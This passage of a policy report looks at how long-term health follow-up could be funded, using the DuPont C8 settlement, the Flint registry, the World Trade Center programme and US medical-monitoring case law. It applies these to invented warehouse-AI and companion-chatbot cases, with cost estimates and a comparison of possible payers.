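Members of the public have no employer to pay for their follow-up. In three American cases, the money came from a lawsuit, a grant and an act of Congress.

The lawsuit concerned PFOA, also called C8, an industrial chemical that DuPont used at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The chemical had contaminated the drinking water of six districts in West Virginia and Ohio. Residents sued in 2001, and under the settlement DuPont paid $70 million, which the residents' lawyers put into a health survey, the C8 Health Project. In 2005 and 2006 the project enrolled 69,030 people, who answered a questionnaire and gave blood. Each could receive $400 for doing both. An estimated four in five adult residents took part, compared with 17% for the World Trade Center registry.

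DuPont and the residents also agreed on three epidemiologists to judge the evidence. By 2012 this panel had found a probable link between the chemical and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. The settlement then required DuPont to pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring and barred it from disputing in court that the chemical could cause those diseases. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, paid $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

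DuPont had therefore paid for research that later cost it nearly ten times as much. Few companies would do this voluntarily. DuPont could not stop the work because it had already handed over the money and did not control the panel.

A state appointee was running Flint, Michigan, when the city switched to corrosive river water in 2014 and lead leached from the pipes. Congress provided money for a registry, and in 2017 Michigan State University received a four-year federal grant of about $14.4 million to run it. A child who was two when the water changed would have been nine when that grant ended, too young for the registry to show how lead affected her schooling as a teenager.

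Congress made a much longer commitment to people exposed to World Trade Center dust and smoke. A 2010 law established the World Trade Center Health Program to monitor and treat them, and in 2015 Congress extended the programme to 2090. New York City pays a tenth of the cost. The law set yearly amounts that could grow only with general inflation, but membership and treatment costs grew faster, so Congress had to add $1 billion in 2022 and about $676 million in 2023. The 2025 cuts at NIOSH, which administers the programme, also affected programme staff. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some of them were among the 328 NIOSH employees whose return the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the day after Berger's order.

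### Suing for check-ups before any illness

In a medical monitoring claim, people whom a company has exposed to a hazard ask a court to make it pay for their check-ups, even though they are not ill. American courts disagree about whether to allow such claims.

West Virginia's highest court accepted claims for medical monitoring in *Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999). The defendant's wrongdoing must have significantly exposed the claimant to a proven hazard, and the exposure must have raised the risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear. The risk must make it reasonable to have examinations that the person would not otherwise need, and a test must exist that can find the disease early. The court did not require a treatment to exist, so its position is closer to that of Schulte and Kaye than to ATSDR's. The residents near Parkersburg relied on this kind of claim when they sued DuPont two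 years later.

In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), Massachusetts's highest court allowed a claim by smokers who wanted the company to pay for CT scans, partly because smoking had already changed their lung tissue. A jury later found for the company. New York's highest court rejected a very similar claim in *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013). In *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005), Michigan's highest court rejected a claim for medical monitoring from people who lived on land contaminated with dioxin. Both courts kept the traditional rule that a person must be injured before suing.

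The US Supreme Court was also wary in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). A railway worker who had been covered in asbestos dust wanted a lump sum for future check-ups. The Court refused, noting that tens of millions of people might have had some exposure that could justify a similar claim. If healthy people collected first, there could be less left for the sick. The recipient of a lump sum can also spend it on something other than check-ups. A fund that pays clinics directly, like the one in the DuPont settlement, avoids this problem.

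No court appears to have ordered an AI or social media company to pay for check-ups for users who are not ill. Parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of their children, but those cases concern harm that has already happened. Many American school districts have sued social media companies for the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems, which is closer to paying for check-ups because the money is meant to help a whole group.

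A claim by the users in Case B, the invented companion chatbot, would probably fail even under West Virginia's rule, because nobody has proved that the chatbot is a hazard. A registry might supply that proof, but someone would have to pay for the registry first. The pickers in Case A, the invented warehouse system, would have a better argument that the system is a hazard, but workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their employer for negligence.

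### What follow-up would cost

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people by the price of an examination and divides by the years between examinations:

yearly cost = people × price ÷ interval

If each check cost $300, an invented price, and took place every three years, following up the 20,000 workers in Case A would cost 20,000 × 300 ÷ 3 = $2 million a year, and following up the 5 million users in Case B would cost $500 million a year. Real prices vary widely. The Rwandan price is one eighth of $300, while the C8 Health Project spent about $1,014 per person enrolled, including payments to participants.

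| Price per examination | Case A, every three years | Case B, every three years |
|---|---|---|
| $37.49 (Rwanda) | $0.25 million | $62 million |
| $300 (invented) | $2 million | $500 million |
| $1,014 (C8 Health Project) | $6.8 million | $1.7 billion |

Neither programme tested shoulders or mood, and Rwandan wages are far below American ones, so the two real prices are only rough limits.

The schedule proposed earlier for Case A has an examination every two years. At $300 an examination, this raises the cost to $3 million a year, which is $150 a worker, or 7.5 cents for each hour of a 2,000-hour working year. If the employer also pays for two hours of the worker's time at $20 an hour, each examination costs another $40.

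Following up former workers could cost far more than examining current ones. Suppose half the workforce leaves every year and the registry follows each person for ten years after they leave. After a decade, it would cover 20,000 current workers and 100,000 former ones. Examining the former workers every two years would cost $15 million a year, five times as much as examining the current staff. Sending them a questionnaire on the same schedule, at an assumed $10 each, would cost $500,000 a year, and the clinic could then examine only those who reported pain.

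Nobody has proposed examining all 5 million users in Case B. Under the earlier schedule, 10,000 volunteers would each answer 14 questionnaires over two years, which would cost $700,000 a year at $10 per questionnaire. If clinicians also interviewed 1,000 volunteers a year at $300 each, the total would be $1 million a year, or 20 cents per user.

Record linkage seems much cheaper by comparison. If it cost 50 cents a person, an invented figure, matching all 5 million users with hospital records once a year would cost $2.5 million. But the firm would first have to identify the users, which would add to the cost and greatly reduce their privacy. Linking only 10,000 volunteers would cost more than the $5,000 this rate implies, because the lawyers, the ethics committee and the secure computer cost about the same for 10,000 people as for a million.

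### Who could pay for AI

Several kinds of payer could afford these costs, so the choice depends more on whether the payer could influence the findings, whether the funding would continue if the company closed, and whether anyone would save money by not looking for harm. No country appears to use any of these funding models to follow up people exposed to AI.

| Model | Independence | If the company fails | Incentive to look for harm |
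|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on providers by use | Good, if a public body collects and spends it | Other providers keep paying | The levy stays the same whatever the findings, but lawsuits may follow |
| Duty on the deployer | Poor, if the employer chooses the clinic | Stops | Weak, because each case found can cost money |
| General taxation | Free of the company, but open to budget cuts | Continues | Officials have no product to protect, but the provider pays nothing |
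| Insurance | Mixed, because the insurer pays the claims | Depends on whether the policy covers past exposure | Insurers want fewer injuries, and also fewer proven ones |
| Settlement | Good, if both sides choose the researchers | Continues, if the money has already been paid | Strong, but only after people have sued |

In Case A the duty should fall mainly on the employer, as it does for silica. The employer knows who is exposed and can change the targets, and it should not be able to pass the cost of its pace of work to taxpayers. To limit the employer's influence, a public body or a joint committee with the union could choose the clinic, and the employer would pay a fixed amount for each worker whatever the clinic found.

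Relying on the employer's duty to pay for follow-up works poorly for former workers, because following them up is the larger expense and they get nothing if the employer closes. The employer could instead pay in advance, on each worker's last day, into a separate fund that a bankruptcy could not touch. In the example above, five questionnaires over ten years would cost $50 for each person who left. A firm with high turnover would pay more, which seems fair if the pace of work is driving people out.

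For Case B, a levy looks better than requiring the firm to pay researchers directly, because the firm could threaten to stop paying. An annual charge of 20 cents per user would cover the volunteers' registry. Charging by use would track the dose more closely, but there is no agreed unit for it. A regulator could start with a charge per active user and refine it later. Free models that people run on their own machines would escape the levy, as exported coal escapes the coal tax.

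The coal fund's history argues for collecting the money early. A levy that only meets this year's bills will fail if people stop using chatbots of this kind before the harm appears. The alternative is to build up a reserve while the product is popular. If follow-up costs C a year for n years and the reserve earns interest at rate i above inflation, the amount needed at the start is

R = C × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ] ÷ i

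For $1 million a year over 30 years at 2%, this comes to

R = 1 × (1 − 1.02⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $22.4 million

This is about $4.50 for each of the 5 million users. A firm could pay the total over its first few years, and the trustee would hold the money outside the firm's accounts. The estimate could easily be too low, as Congress found with the World Trade Center programme, so the regulator would have to review it every few years and raise the levy while the companies were still in business.

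Taxpayers would probably still have to pay if the reserve ran out. The law that created the levy could therefore state the trustee's duties to each volunteer, such as sending questionnaires, reporting results and keeping records. It could also give volunteers the right to sue if the trustee stopped performing them. Wiley had such a right, unlike the families in Flint, who had a grant with an end date.
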